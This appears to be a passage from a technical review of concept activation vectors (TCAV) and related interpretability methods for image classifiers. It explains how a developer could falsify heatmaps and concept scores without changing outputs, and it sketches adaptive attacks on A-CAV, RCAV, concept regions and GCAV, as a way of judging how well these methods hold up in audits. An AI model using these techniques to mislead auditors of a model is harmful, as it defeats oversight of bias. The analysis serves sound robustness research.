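In experiments with handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, Anders and colleagues altered networks so that their heatmaps took the shape of the number 42. The false heatmaps had a similarity of about 0.8 to this target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single altered network could produce false heatmaps with three gradient-based methods. The result is stronger than Heo and colleagues' in one respect, because the altered networks approximately preserved the probabilities for every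 class as well as the overall accuracy.

As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient that points off the surface. In the bank example, this gives about $(0.9,\,0.09,\,0.03)$ for both models, which exposes the discrimination again. For real pictures, an analyst must first estimate the surface. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and Anders and colleagues expect it to be difficult and to require a lot of computation for ImageNet. They also tested the remedy against an adaptive attack by training networks to falsify the corrected heatmaps directly. For the clothing pictures, the corrected heatmaps were considerably more robust than ordinary ones.

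### Applying the argument to TCAV

Neither group tested concept scores, so what follows is an inference from their work. The gradient $g$ and the CAV $v$ in a sensitivity each have a part along the surface formed by the activations of real pictures and a part pointing off it:

$$S_C(x)=g_{\parallel}\cdot v_{\parallel}+g_{\perp}\cdot v_{\perp}.$$

Here $\parallel$ marks the part along the surface and $\perp$ marks the part off it. Suppose the developer changes only the layers after the one the auditor analyses. The activations and the CAV then stay the same. If the outputs for real pictures also stay the same, the first term can't change, but the second can take any value as long as $v_{\perp}$ isn't zero.

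The smaller $v_{\perp}$ is, the larger the off-surface gradient the developer needs to make the sensitivity negative. If the first term is 0.4, the gradient must exceed 2 when $v_{\perp}$ has a length of 0.2, and 40 when the length is 0.01. A gradient that large might be detectable, because slight noise in the activations would change the network's output.

For some CAVs, the developer cannot manipulate the concept score this way. Suppose an auditor of the imaginary bank computes a CAV for "male" by subtracting the average of real female applicants from the average of real male applicants. With gender coded as 1 and −1, and men earning one unit more on average, the CAV is $(2,\,1,\,0.4)$. The sensitivity is $1.8+0.1=1.9$ for the original model and $1.8+400.1-400=1.9$ for the altered one. Every applicant satisfies the tax rule, so any difference between averages of applicants does too, and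 the alteration that distorts the ordinary gradient has no effect on the concept score.

TCAV may therefore have an advantage over heatmaps. The theorem allows a developer to falsify almost all the entries of a heatmap, but a concept score depends on the gradient along a single direction, which the model's behaviour may determine.

The advantage is not complete, because the bank's data lie on a flat surface, while the surface of real activations is probably curved. Imagine a layer with two activations in which all real pictures lie on the curve $a_2=a_1^2$, and a model whose output is $a_1$. The non-concept examples are at $(0,0)$ and the concept examples at $(1,1)$, so the CAV is $(1,1)$ and every sensitivity is 1. Now compare a second model with the output

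$$a_1-2\,(a_2-a_1^2).$$

The bracket is zero everywhere on the curve, so both models give the same output for every real picture. But at a class image with first activation $a_1$, the second model's sensitivity is $-1+4a_1$. If the class images have values of $a_1$ between −0.2 and 0.2, all their sensitivities are negative and the sign-count score drops from 1 to 0. Both models still give an output of 0 for the non-concept examples and 1 for the concept examples. (A finite step along the CAV, which *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) uses in place of the gradient, would reveal this if it went all the way from one set to the other.)

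In principle, a developer can change a TCAV score completely without changing the model's outputs on real pictures. Whether this is feasible for a real network depends on how far its CAVs, at the class images, point off the surface that real images lie on. Neither group measured this. The developer also has more freedom if the concept examples are unlike the model's normal inputs, as when a company that sells an X-ray classifier has no commercial reason to preserve its outputs for striped fabrics.

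Off-surface gradients can also affect models that nobody has manipulated. Anders and colleagues describe this part of the gradient as essentially random because training does not determine it. Two developers could therefore train networks that make the same predictions but unintentionally get different concept scores.

If the developer also changes earlier layers, the activations change, and so does the CAV. Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Concept Removal* that multiplying a layer's activations by a constant shrinks the CAV. Suppose a developer multiplies them by ten and divides the next layer's weights by ten, so that every output stays the same. The gradient shrinks to a tenth, and so does a CAV from logistic regression without a penalty on its weights. The average sensitivity is then a hundredth of what it was, but the sign-count score and Captum's ratio don't change.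 If the CAV is a difference of means, it grows tenfold, which cancels out the smaller gradient. A plain average of sensitivities is therefore a poor basis for comparing two models unless the analyst has fixed the scale.

### Training that lowers concept sensitivity

Some developers openly lower a network's sensitivity to a concept to stop it from using a shortcut. A lower TCAV score afterwards might mean that the network no longer relies on the concept. The score might also fall, without any intent to deceive, only because the measurement has changed, for example if the network now represents the concept in a direction that the CAV doesn't capture.

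Data that still contain the shortcut can't show whether a network relies on it. If every picture of a zero is red, a network that recognises red and a network that recognises round shapes give the same answers. The developer needs test pictures in which colour no longer predicts the digit, such as zeros in other colours. A network that still relies on colour will misclassify many of the pictures that a network relying on shape gets right.

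*Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) fine-tunes a network with a penalty that grows as the gradient of the loss points more closely along or against the concept activation vector (CAV). Three of the paper's four datasets contain handwritten digits, with colour, a grey patch at the edge or texture as the shortcut. The fourth, BFFHQ, contains faces to be classified by gender. Most of its training pictures show young women or old men, and the test pictures show old women and young men.

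| Dataset | Shortcut | TCAV score before | TCAV score after | Accuracy with bias broken, before | Accuracy with bias broken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Colour | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.1% | 41.8% |
| DecoyMNIST | Grey patch | 0.57 | 0.45 | 52.8% | 98.6% |
| TextureMNIST | Texture | 0.68 | 0.43 | 11.2% | 48.8% |
| BFFHQ | Age | 0.78 | 0.13 | 56.9% | 63.0% |

Accuracy rose on all four datasets, so the networks did rely less on the shortcuts, but the TCAV scores are a poor guide to how much less. The score fell most for the age bias, from 0.78 to 0.13, yet accuracy rose by only 6 points, to not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The score fell least for the grey patches, from 0.57 to 0.45, while accuracy rose by 46 points. Somebody who saw only the scores would have concluded that the age bias had almost disappeared and that the grey patches were still a problem.

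The first row shows a more serious problem, because the score missed the network's reliance on colour. Before the training, the score for colour was 0.52, which normally means that a concept has no consistent effect. Yet the network's accuracy on recoloured digits was close to zero, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have been relying almost entirely on colour. The score may have missed this because the concept was colour in general, while each digit had its own colour. A direction that separates coloured patches from random shapes need not favour any particular digit.

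The low scores after training are also hard to interpret. Taken literally, a score of 0.13 means that the concept now consistently counts against the class, not that it has stopped mattering. The penalty shrinks the sensitivities, but the score depends only on their signs, so even a completely successful correction could leave tiny sensitivities that happen to be mostly negative.

The results also depend on how well the CAV represents the shortcut. Gupta and colleagues found that the colour-biased network's CAV for "red" did not distinguish red from red zeros. So they learned the CAV in DINO, a large network trained on many unlabelled images, and translated it into the activations of the small network. Accuracy on the recoloured digits was 41.8% with the translated CAV and 27.0% with the small network's own CAV. On BFFHQ, it was 63.0% with the translated CAV and 59.4% with the small network's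 own.

### Removing a concept from a layer

Klochkov and colleagues penalise the length of the CAV instead of the sensitivity. They reason that if a layer contained no information about a concept, the linear classifier's weights would shrink to zero. They also add a step that normalises the activations, since the network could otherwise shrink the weights just by rescaling.

The evaluation used worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of test pictures sorted by class and shortcut, such as blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women. It rose from 79.7% to 83.9% for hair colour with gender as the shortcut, and from 93.0% to 96.5% for digits on striped backgrounds. For coloured digits it rose from 0.2% to 57.4%, though with large differences between runs.

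On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a shortcut for the type of bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 85.5% to 68.2%. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that low-level features such as backgrounds are harder to remove. The fall does not prove that the network relied more on the background, because the training may also have damaged its ability to recognise birds. Comparing accuracy across groups would help separate these explanations, because general damage should lower accuracy even where bird and background match, while greater reliance on the background should widen the gap between matching and mismatched pictures.

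Accuracy depended heavily on which layers were penalised. In one experiment, the angle of background stripes revealed the digit during training, and the test used digits without stripes. Penalising only the layer before the output gave one network an accuracy of 84%. Also penalising its widest middle layer raised this to about 98%. In another network, accuracy on plain digits ranged from about 20% to 96% depending on the layers chosen, while accuracy on striped digits never fell below 90%. (The table with these figures seems to have its training and test headings swapped.) Lowering the concept signal at a few layers therefore doesn't guarantee that the network has stopped using the concept.

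Klochkov and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish professors from primary school teachers and removed the concept of gender. The sensitivities to gender, glasses and youth fell, with gender the largest of the three without concept removal and the smallest with it. A linear classifier could no longer detect gender in the last layer better than by guessing. The sign-count scores for all three concepts were close to 0 or 1, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed this improvement.

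### An independent comparison

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested this kind of correction independently in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They compared five methods, including RR-ClArC, which penalises the square of the concept sensitivity. They deliberately made the task hard, with most datasets having 800 training pictures and only eight in each group that went against the bias.

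With correct labels for the shortcut, RR-ClArC improved accuracy in eight of nine tests, measured as the average of the accuracies for the four combinations of class and shortcut. The largest gain was on artificial pictures of squares, from 51.1% to 79.6%. For classifying blond hair with gender as the shortcut, the gains were only about 2 points.

The exception was one of two tests on microscope pictures of tissue. In both, the shortcut was a colour cast that differed between hospitals. When the colour cast was unevenly distributed between healthy and cancerous tissue, the average fell from 75.4% to 75.1%. In the other test, with a symmetrical distribution, it rose from 55.3% to 81.3%. The failure may be due more to the choice of settings than to the penalty itself, since the validation data contained only two pictures from each of the smallest groups. The correction still had some effect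 in the failed test, where the worst-group accuracy rose from 42.1% to 54.9%.

Delzer and Bender warn that P-ClArC, a related correction method, could fail. P-ClArC removes the CAV's direction from the activations. If the developer then retrains the earlier layers, the network may learn to represent the shortcut in a different direction, which the old CAV no longer matches. The same could presumably happen with a sensitivity penalty based on a fixed CAV. The score for the old CAV would then be low even though the network still used the shortcut.

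Computing a new CAV after the training would be a sensible check, but it might not be enough. Pahde and colleagues tested concept scores on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds where they knew which concepts the networks had to rely on. With VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, PatternCAV fully captured this dependence, but CAVs from ordinary linear classifiers understated it. A low score from a new CAV could therefore still result from the fitting method.

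Pictures that break the bias are useful against a dishonest developer for the same reason. Suppose a developer altered the colour-biased digit network so that its concept score for colour became neutral but its outputs for real pictures stayed the same. The network would still misread nearly every recoloured digit. If the developer had preserved the outputs only for pictures with the usual colours, testing the network on recoloured digits would show whether its reliance on colour had also changed.

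## Tests of concept vectors built to be more stable

Researchers have proposed several changes to TCAV to make its scores more robust. They tested these changes for stability between random draws, false findings about irrelevant concepts, or resistance to attack, and success in one test doesn't imply success in the others.

### A-CAV: wider margins and averaged classifiers

Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, wanted concept vectors that could find pictures of a concept in a large collection and would do so equally well whatever random examples the analyst drew. Their adversarial CAV, or A-CAV, starts by altering the pictures. They change every concept and non-concept input $x$ to

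$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x F_k(x)\big),$$

where $F_k$ is the network's output for the class $k$ that it already predicts for $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number between 0.0001 and 0.1. This is the fast gradient sign method turned around, since it makes the network more confident instead of fooling it. Soni and colleagues reason that the network predicts different classes for the two sets, so the change pushes their activations apart and leaves a wider margin for the boundary.

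They also train ten classifiers on different random draws and average the resulting vectors. Using 100 classifiers brought no further improvement.

A variant called OA-CAV makes the non-concept activations orthogonal to the concept activations. Soni and colleagues subtract from each non-concept activation the part that can be written as a linear combination of the concept activations, then draw the classifier's negative examples from what is left.

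The tests used three image classifiers adapted to 20 ImageNet classes and ranked test pictures by how well they matched a concept. "Fins" should retrieve two kinds of shark, and "tail" and "fur" should retrieve two kinds of cat. The table gives each method's recall, the share of the right pictures it retrieved, averaged over 50 random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Network and concept | TCAV | A-CAV | OA-CAV |
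|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 18.35% (11.08) | 76.83% (3.44) | 79.66% (3.49) |
| VGG16, tail | 51.92% (20.85) | 80.60% (6.40) | 67.08% (12.88) |
| VGG16, fur | 42.92% (10.55) | 56.36% (3.98) | 50.96% (7.42) |
| ResNet18, fins | 43.89% (19.28) | 62.34% (6.04) | 66.51% (12.29) |
| ResNet18, tail | 67.26% (14.79) | 77.11% (4.17) | 72.87% (6.67) |
| ResNet18, fur | 56.11% (17.87) | 71.83% (4.62) | 76.92% (8.11) |
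| AlexNet, fins | 36.87% (22.16) | 64.72% (11.02) | 65.56% (7.58) |
| AlexNet, tail | 41.79% (14.56) | 60.06% (5.23) | 47.31% (11.09) |

This section omits the published results for AlexNet and "fur" because they match the VGG16 results digit for digit, which must be a copying error. The paper's text also says that OA-CAV did best in that case, but it ranks behind A-CAV in the printed numbers.

A-CAV clearly varies less between seeds than TCAV. With VGG16 and "fins", ordinary CAVs retrieved between 1% and 41% of the sharks depending on the seed, and A-CAVs between 66% and 83%. Averaging ten classifiers probably explains much of this, as it would for any CAV. Soni and colleagues credit orthogonalisation as well, but OA-CAV varied more than A-CAV in seven of the eight rows. (Their description of the set-up leaves some doubt about whether A-CAV also used orthogonalised activations.)

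The higher recall is harder to interpret. Many pictures of fins are presumably pictures that the network classifies as sharks, and the first step then pushes their activations towards "shark". If this adds a small multiple $c$ of the shark output's gradient $g$ to the CAV $v$, the sensitivity becomes

$$(v+c\,g)\cdot g=v\cdot g+c\,\|g\|^2 .$$

The added term is positive whatever the concept is, so an A-CAV may retrieve sharks partly because it points towards the network's shark class. The adapted VGG16 could already recognise its 20 classes with 91.2% accuracy. Testing an irrelevant concept that often appears in pictures of sharks, such as open water, would show how large this effect is, but Soni and colleagues didn't do so.

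Orthogonalisation can also distort the vector. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (3, 4) for the concept set and (0, 4) for the non-concept set. The averages differ only in the first activation, so the difference of means is (3, 0). The part of (0, 4) orthogonal to (3, 4) is (−1.92, 1.44), and subtracting this from (3, 4) gives (4.92, 2.56). This vector is rotated 27 degrees from the difference of means, towards an activation whose average is the same in both sets. The problem could also arise in real layers with many non-negative activations, because any two sets of pictures will have similar averages for many of them, although a trained classifier needn't behave exactly like a difference of means.

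Soni and colleagues also claim that A-CAV helps against adversarial attacks. They altered the test pictures step by step until the network misclassified them, then measured how far the pictures had moved from the concept. In their graph, the altered pictures stay closer to the A-CAV than to the ordinary CAV at every level of perturbation.

This is weak evidence that A-CAVs can resist an attacker, because the attack targeted the prediction, used no knowledge of A-CAV and didn't alter the concept examples. The distance measure is also questionable because it is the inverse of the sensitivity. Doubling a CAV's length doubles every sensitivity and halves every distance without changing the vector's direction. If A-CAVs are simply longer than ordinary CAVs, they will look more robust on this graph, and Soni and colleagues don't mention equalizing the lengths.

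### RCAV: a finite step and a stricter test

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues replace TCAV's gradient with a step of a definite length along the CAV and call the method RCAV. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ as a function of the layer's activations, the sensitivity of image $x$ becomes

$$s(x)=p_k\!\left(f_\ell(x)+\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right)-p_k\big(f_\ell(x)\big),$$

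where the step length $\alpha$ is 10 in their experiments. The score for a class is the share of its images with $s(x)\ge 0$, minus 0.5, so a score of 0 is neutral.

A longer step can skate over small ripples in the output. Adding a slow rise to the earlier sine example gives

$$h(a)=5+0.1a+0.01\sin(1000a),$$

whose slope still reverses between $a=0$ and $a=\pi/1000$. A step of length 1, however, raises the output by 0.108 from the first point and by 0.092 from the second, which correctly reflects the slow rise.

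RCAV also replaces the t-test with a permutation test. Pfau and colleagues shuffle the labels among the example pictures, fit a new vector and compute its score, repeating this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of these vectors whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the original vector's score. Because they test several concepts and layers, they apply the Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold for each test stricter as the number of tests grows.

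A hypothetical example shows why the two tests can disagree. Suppose that 500 TCAV runs have an average score of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the average is 0.0045, so a t-test finds a highly significant difference from 0.5. But if the scores of meaningless vectors also scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about three quarters of them are at least as far from 0.5 as 0.53 is. Adding more runs with a similar average and spread would make the t-test result more significant, but not the permutation test result.

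#### Agreement with measured effects

The main strength of the RCAV study is that it checks scores against an independent measurement. Pfau and colleagues took microscope pictures of lymph nodes, increased the contrast of the cancerous tissue and trained a classifier on the result, so that contrast became a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each test picture by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. Because this counterfactual edit changes only the concept, the change in output shows how much the network relies on it for that picture.

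RCAV's ranking of the pictures nearly matched their ranking by measured effect. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85 for RCAV and −0.09 for TCAV, so RCAV ordered 92% of pairs correctly and TCAV 45%, slightly worse than guessing.

The main comparison slightly overstates RCAV's advantage because it uses the layer where TCAV did worst. At three other layers, TCAV ordered 68% to 70% of the pairs correctly, and RCAV ordered 83% to 91% correctly. RCAV did better at all four layers, but the claim that TCAV explanations are no better than random holds at only one.

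The finite step may also not explain the improvement. Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's failure to its assumption that the output changes linearly. Yet when they lengthened the step from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10, the average change in predicted probability rose from 0.00002 to 0.0002 and then to 0.002, so the average response was linear over this range. Even the shortest step, which should behave almost like a gradient, ordered 81% of the pairs correctly.

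A likelier explanation is that RCAV measures changes in predicted probability, which is also how the researchers measured the true effect. When the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, it hardly changes even if the network's raw output does. The paper also describes TCAV sensitivity as a cosine similarity, which discards the gradient's length and so loses much of the information about which pictures' predictions change most. A fair test of the finite step would compare RCAV with the gradient of the predicted probability, keeping the gradient's length.

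On a second dataset, pictures of clothes with artificial textures, RCAV ordered only 64% of the pairs correctly, against 53% for TCAV. RCAV worked at just two neighbouring layers and detected nothing at the others. Pfau and colleagues found that changing a picture's texture shifted its activations in quite different directions from picture to picture, so no single vector can represent such a concept well.

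#### Irrelevant concepts

To count false positives, Pfau and colleagues paired colours with aprons and textures with great white sharks, because these concepts and classes seemed unrelated. Every pair was significant under TCAV. RCAV's false positive rates were 5% for colours and 13% for textures before correction for multiple tests, and 0% for both afterwards.

There were few tests. The published percentages fit 20 tests for colour (four colours at five layers) and 15 for texture (three textures at five layers), so 13% would mean two results out of 15. The researchers also acknowledge that the right answers are unknown. A network might well use colour to recognise aprons, in which case some of TCAV's "false" positives would be correct.

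The permutation test accounts for most of the difference between TCAV's and RCAV's false positive rates. For the shark textures, replacing TCAV's t-test with the permutation test lowered its rate from 100% to 60%, and replacing RCAV's permutation test with the t-test raised its rate from 13% to 93%.

#### What an attacker could still do

None of these experiments included an attacker. Pfau and colleagues mention earlier work that tested explanations against adversarial attacks, but they consider those tests not directly relevant to the uses they have in mind.

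The permutation test would probably not detect altered concept examples. Shuffling the labels spreads the altered pictures over both groups, so only the vector trained on the original labels points in the attacker's direction. A concept that an attacker has made to look important should therefore pass the test easily. The test may even make it easier to hide a concept, because the attacker only has to bring its score close enough to neutral that the concept fails the test, rather than push the score below neutral.

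The finite step gives some protection against an altered model, depending on its length. In the curved example of the previous section, the altered model's output was $a_1-2(a_2-a_1^2)$. Starting from the non-concept examples at (0, 0) and covering a fraction $t$ of the distance to the concept examples at (1, 1) changes this output by

$$t-2(t-t^2)=2t^2-t .$$

This is still negative for any step shorter than half the distance. Replacing the factor 2 with 11 lets a developer hide the concept from tests with steps of up to 90% of the distance, but it also makes the gradient much steeper. The steps in the RCAV experiments may well have been short by this standard, since they changed the predicted probability by only 0.002 on average.

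### Concept activation regions: from a direction to a neighbourhood

A single direction works badly if a concept occupies several separate regions of a layer's activation space. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) give the example of a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The network must separate the four animals, but it need not put the two striped ones on the same side of a flat boundary. Tigers and zebras could lie at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two.

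They therefore describe a concept by a region. A kernel function $\kappa$ measures how close two activation vectors are, usually as

$$\kappa(h,h')=e^{-\gamma^2\|h-h'\|^2},$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls quickly towards 0 with distance. At any point $h$, the concept density is the average closeness to the concept examples minus the average closeness to the non-concept examples:

$$\rho(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\in P}\kappa\big(h,f_\ell(x)\big)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\in N_C}\kappa\big(h,f_\ell(x)\big),$$

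where $P$ and $N_C$ are the concept and non-concept sets, each of size $N$. The places where the density is positive would already form a region. To save computing time, Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the boundary with a support vector classifier that uses the same kernel. The importance score, which they call TCAR, is the share of class images whose activations fall inside the region.

TCAR, a counterpart to TCAV, measures whether the chosen layer represents zebras as striped, whereas TCAV tries to measure whether that representation makes the output "zebra" more likely. TCAR uses no gradient and doesn't depend on anything in the network after the chosen layer. A network that represents stripes at that layer but doesn't use them afterward would therefore still get a high TCAR score.

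Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the true share of examples in each class that show the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on handwritten digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeat recordings, and 0.86 and 0.52 on bird pictures. TCAR is clearly better at detecting which concepts occur in a class. But a concept can occur in every example of a class without affecting the model's decision, so TCAV's lower correlations don't prove that its importance scores were wrong. The paper's appendix defines a sensitivity that replaces the CAV with the gradient of the concept density. This would be closer to what TCAV measures, but the paper doesn't use it for these scores.

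They also prove that the explanations don't change if someone rotates a layer's activations and reverses the rotation in the next layer. This is a sensible requirement, since the network still computes the same function. A CAV computed from a difference of means meets it too, because the rotation turns the CAV and the class gradient together and leaves their dot product the same.

For the adversarial test, they used the handwritten digits. They changed each pixel of a test picture by at most 0.1, in whatever way shifted the network's prediction most, and replaced a growing share of the test set with these altered pictures.

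| Share of altered pictures | Correlation of TCAR with the true share |
|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.97 |
| 70% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.90 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR is robust to adversarial perturbations in this setting. The fall is small, but they give no figures for TCAV, whose scores may have changed just as little.

The correlation can also stay high when the scores change a lot. Every digit in the test either always has a concept or never has it (an 8 always contains a loop), so the true shares are all 0 or 1. If altered pictures lowered every correct score of 1 to 0.3 and left the zeros unchanged, the correlation would still be perfect, but an analyst reading individual scores would be badly misled.

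Above all, the attack was designed to change the prediction, not to move images into or out of a concept's region. An attacker who targeted the region might find TCAR scores easier to falsify than TCAV scores. To change whether a class image counts toward the TCAR score, the attacker only has to move the image's activations across the region's boundary, whereas TCAV requires changing the gradient.

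### GCAV: one vector for all layers

TCAV gives a separate score for each layer, and the scores often disagree. *GCAV* proposes a global CAV that combines the layers. The method begins with ordinary CAVs and processes them in three stages:

1. For each layer, a small network called an autoencoder compresses the CAV into a list of standard length, usually 4,096 numbers, and learns to restore it.
2. Another network adjusts the compressed vectors so that those for the same concept at different layers become similar to each other and dissimilar to vectors from random pictures.
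3. A fusion network weighs the adjusted vectors and averages them into one global vector. The autoencoders then translate this vector back into a CAV for each layer, and the analyst computes sign-count scores as usual.

The fusion network is trained to minimise the variance of the scores across layers, plus a penalty for translated vectors that point away from the originals. The variance term has three times the weight of the penalty.

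The scores became much more uniform across layers. For "dotted" and zebras in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation between layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. But the researchers trained the fusion network to make the scores uniform, so this isn't independent evidence that they are more accurate. When the researchers removed the terms that keep the new vectors close to the originals, all scores collapsed to about 0.5, making them stable but uninformative.

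Concept scores may not need to agree across layers. Delzer and Bender note that the right layer depends heavily on the concept and the network, and that earlier layers may represent some concepts better. If a network represents dots in its early layers but no longer distinguishes them in later ones, the scores should differ between layers, and a method that evens them out removes real information.

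The settings also affect the scores. The average score of "striped" for zebras was 0.70 with the default settings, 0.84 when the researchers gave variance and consistency equal weight in the fusion stage, and 0.51 when they gave more weight to similarity between layers in the second stage. An analyst could therefore report that stripes matter a great deal or not at all by changing the settings rather than the images, although anyone who asked for the settings could see that they were unusual.

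#### The attack on "dotted"

GCAV is the only one of these methods whose designers tested it against tampering with the concept examples. They used targeted token pushing to move pictures of dots towards stripes at GoogLeNet's mixed5a layer.

| | Score at mixed5a before | After | Average over layers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GCAV | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

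The average over the layers rose by 0.29 for TCAV and by 0.16 for GCAV, a little over half as much. At the attacked layer, the rises were 0.44 and 0.11. The researchers report the changes as percentages, which for the average are 61.77% for TCAV and 42.63% for GCAV. These percentages make GCAV look only moderately better because it started from a lower score, so the same absolute rise counts as a larger percentage.

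An analyst would interpret a score by its distance from 0.5. With TCAV, the attack made dots look important for "zebra". With GCAV, dots went from counting somewhat against "zebra" to having no consistent effect, so the attack erased the original finding without making dots look important.

The explanation for GCAV's advantage is not entirely convincing. *GCAV* calls the method "inherently more robust" to attacks on specific layers because the fusion draws on all of them. But token pushing alters the pictures, which changes the activations at every layer. If the average covers GoogLeNet's nine main blocks, the TCAV scores at the eight blocks that weren't attacked rose by about 0.27 each. For GCAV, the average rose more than the score at the attacked layer, so the fused vector seems to have spread part of the disturbance to the other layers.

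The experiment also covers only one concept, one class and one attacked layer, and it reports no margins of error. It is unclear whether the researchers retrained the three stages on the altered pictures or reused the networks they had trained on clean ones. They used the original version of the attack, which targets one layer and does not account for the fusion.

### Why the attacker has to know the defence

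A defence may stop an existing attack only because it makes the gradients uninformative, which may also be true of the hardened bottleneck models. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* cites a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner whose title includes the phrase "obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security". In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses everything they know about the defence to look for harmful changes in another way.

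For GCAV, an adaptive attack would be easy to write down. Instead of pushing the concept pictures towards the target at one layer, the attacker would push at all layers together:

$$\delta_i=\underset{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{\ell}\omega_\ell\,\big\|f_\ell(x_i+\delta)-\mu_{\ell,C'}\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\mu_{\ell,C'}$ is the average activation of the target concept at layer $\ell$, and the weights $\omega_\ell$ put the layers on a common scale. The attacker has to use the same small pixel changes for several goals, so the effect at each layer could be weaker than in an attack on that layer alone. But the fusion network would then receive vectors that are all wrong in the same way, so its bias toward agreement between layers would no longer hinder the attack.

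An analyst using A-CAV first adds a small pattern to each picture, so an attacker could choose a pixel change that brings the picture to the target once the pattern is added. The sign function in the A-CAV formula is flat almost everywhere and gives no useful gradient, but the attacker can recompute the pattern at every step and treat it as fixed in between.

RCAV fits its vector with logistic regression on the activations, so ordinary token pushing should work on it unmodified. The attacker would only need to check the result with RCAV's finite step instead of the gradient. For concept regions, the attacker could push concept images into another concept's cluster, so that the classifier draws its boundary around the wrong cluster.

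These are proposals, and some might fail. Nobody will know how well these methods resist a competent attacker until someone tests them with the same pixel limit as the original attack and reports the scores before and after manipulation. Testing both hiding and exaggerating a concept would also be useful, since the GCAV case covers only exaggeration.

More recent work hasn't filled the gap. *ConEx* (2026), which makes concept-based saliency maps, uses the difference of means because it is "more robust to perturbations" than classifiers such as the support vector machine, a claim for which it cites a 2019 paper by Martin and Weller. But a difference of means, whether PatternCAV or FastCAV, still moves with any shift an attacker produces in the means. Schnoor and colleagues left for future work a general investigation of how robust CAVs are.

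### What each method could protect

The table sets out what the designers of each method tested.

| Method | What changes | Tested against | Result | Adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-CAV | Pictures pushed away from the boundary; average of ten classifiers | 50 random seeds | Recall of sharks for "fins" on VGG16 rose from 18.35% to 76.83%; standard deviation fell from 11.08 to 3.44 | No |
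| A-CAV | As above | Test pictures altered to change the prediction | Altered pictures stayed closer to the concept (graph only) | No |
| RCAV | Finite step instead of gradient; permutation test | Measured effect of changing contrast | Kendall's tau 0.85, against −0.09 for TCAV at the same layer | No attacker |
| RCAV | As above | Concepts that seem irrelevant | 0% false positives after correction, against 100% for TCAV | No attacker |
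| Concept activation regions | Region instead of direction; no gradient | Digits altered to change the prediction | Correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.90 with all pictures altered | No |
| GCAV | One vector fused from all layers | Concept pictures pushed towards another concept at one layer | Average score rose by 0.16, against 0.29 for TCAV | No |

None of the methods prevents altered concept examples from affecting the result. Concept regions limit the damage from a few bad examples. Because the kernel never exceeds 1, replacing one of 200 examples changes the density at any point by at most 1/200, whereas a single extreme example can move an average much further. This bound is little help if the attacker has altered the whole set, as Brown and Kvinge did. GCAV reduced the effect of altering the whole set in the one case tested.

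Averaging classifiers, as in A-CAV, protects against an unlucky draw of non-concept examples, but not against bias in the collection they are drawn from. The same is true of TCAV's repeated runs. RCAV and ConEx use the examples of other concepts as non-concept examples, which prevents anyone from choosing a convenient set of random photographs but makes each concept's vector depend on the other concepts' examples. If each CAV is a difference of means and the $K$ concept sets are of equal size, moving the mean of one set by $d$ moves the CAV of every other concept by $-d/(K-1)$. With four colours, tampering with the pictures of red also shifts the vectors for blue, green and yellow, each by a third as much as the vector for red and in the opposite direction.

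In A-CAV, RCAV and TCAR, each class image still counts as one vote, so an attacker who alters only a few images can change the score by no more than their share of the votes. The same limit holds in GCAV as long as the vector stays fixed. But GCAV uses class images to calculate the variance between layers when training its fusion network, so if the analyst trains and tests on the same images, altered ones could influence the vector as well as their own votes. RCAV probably makes each vote harder to change, because the attacker has to alter the network's response over the whole step.

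A developer who changes the model can still falsify A-CAV and GCAV scores by manipulating the gradient, just as they can with TCAV scores. RCAV scores are harder to falsify if the step is long enough and the developer doesn't know its length. TCAR is the only one of these scores that a developer can't change by altering the layers after the one the analyst examines, because its calculation doesn't use those layers. For the same reason, it can't show whether they use the concept.

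## What manipulability means for audits

An audit based on concept scores would be difficult even if nobody tampered with the scores. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, used TCAV to look for gender bias in classifiers that tell doctors from nurses. They trained five versions, lowering the share of men among the doctors from 100% to 0% while raising it among the nurses from 0% to 100%. The table compares the TCAV scores for "man" and "woman", in percent, with the accuracy gap, which is the difference in accuracy between men and women in the same occupation, averaged over the two occupations.

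| Men among the doctors in training | Accuracy gap (points) | "Man", doctors | "Woman", doctors | "Man", nurses | "Woman", nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 100 | 54 | 98 | 56 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 96 | 57 | 93 | 57 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 89 | 82 | 90 | 84 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 58 | 91 | 60 | 92 |
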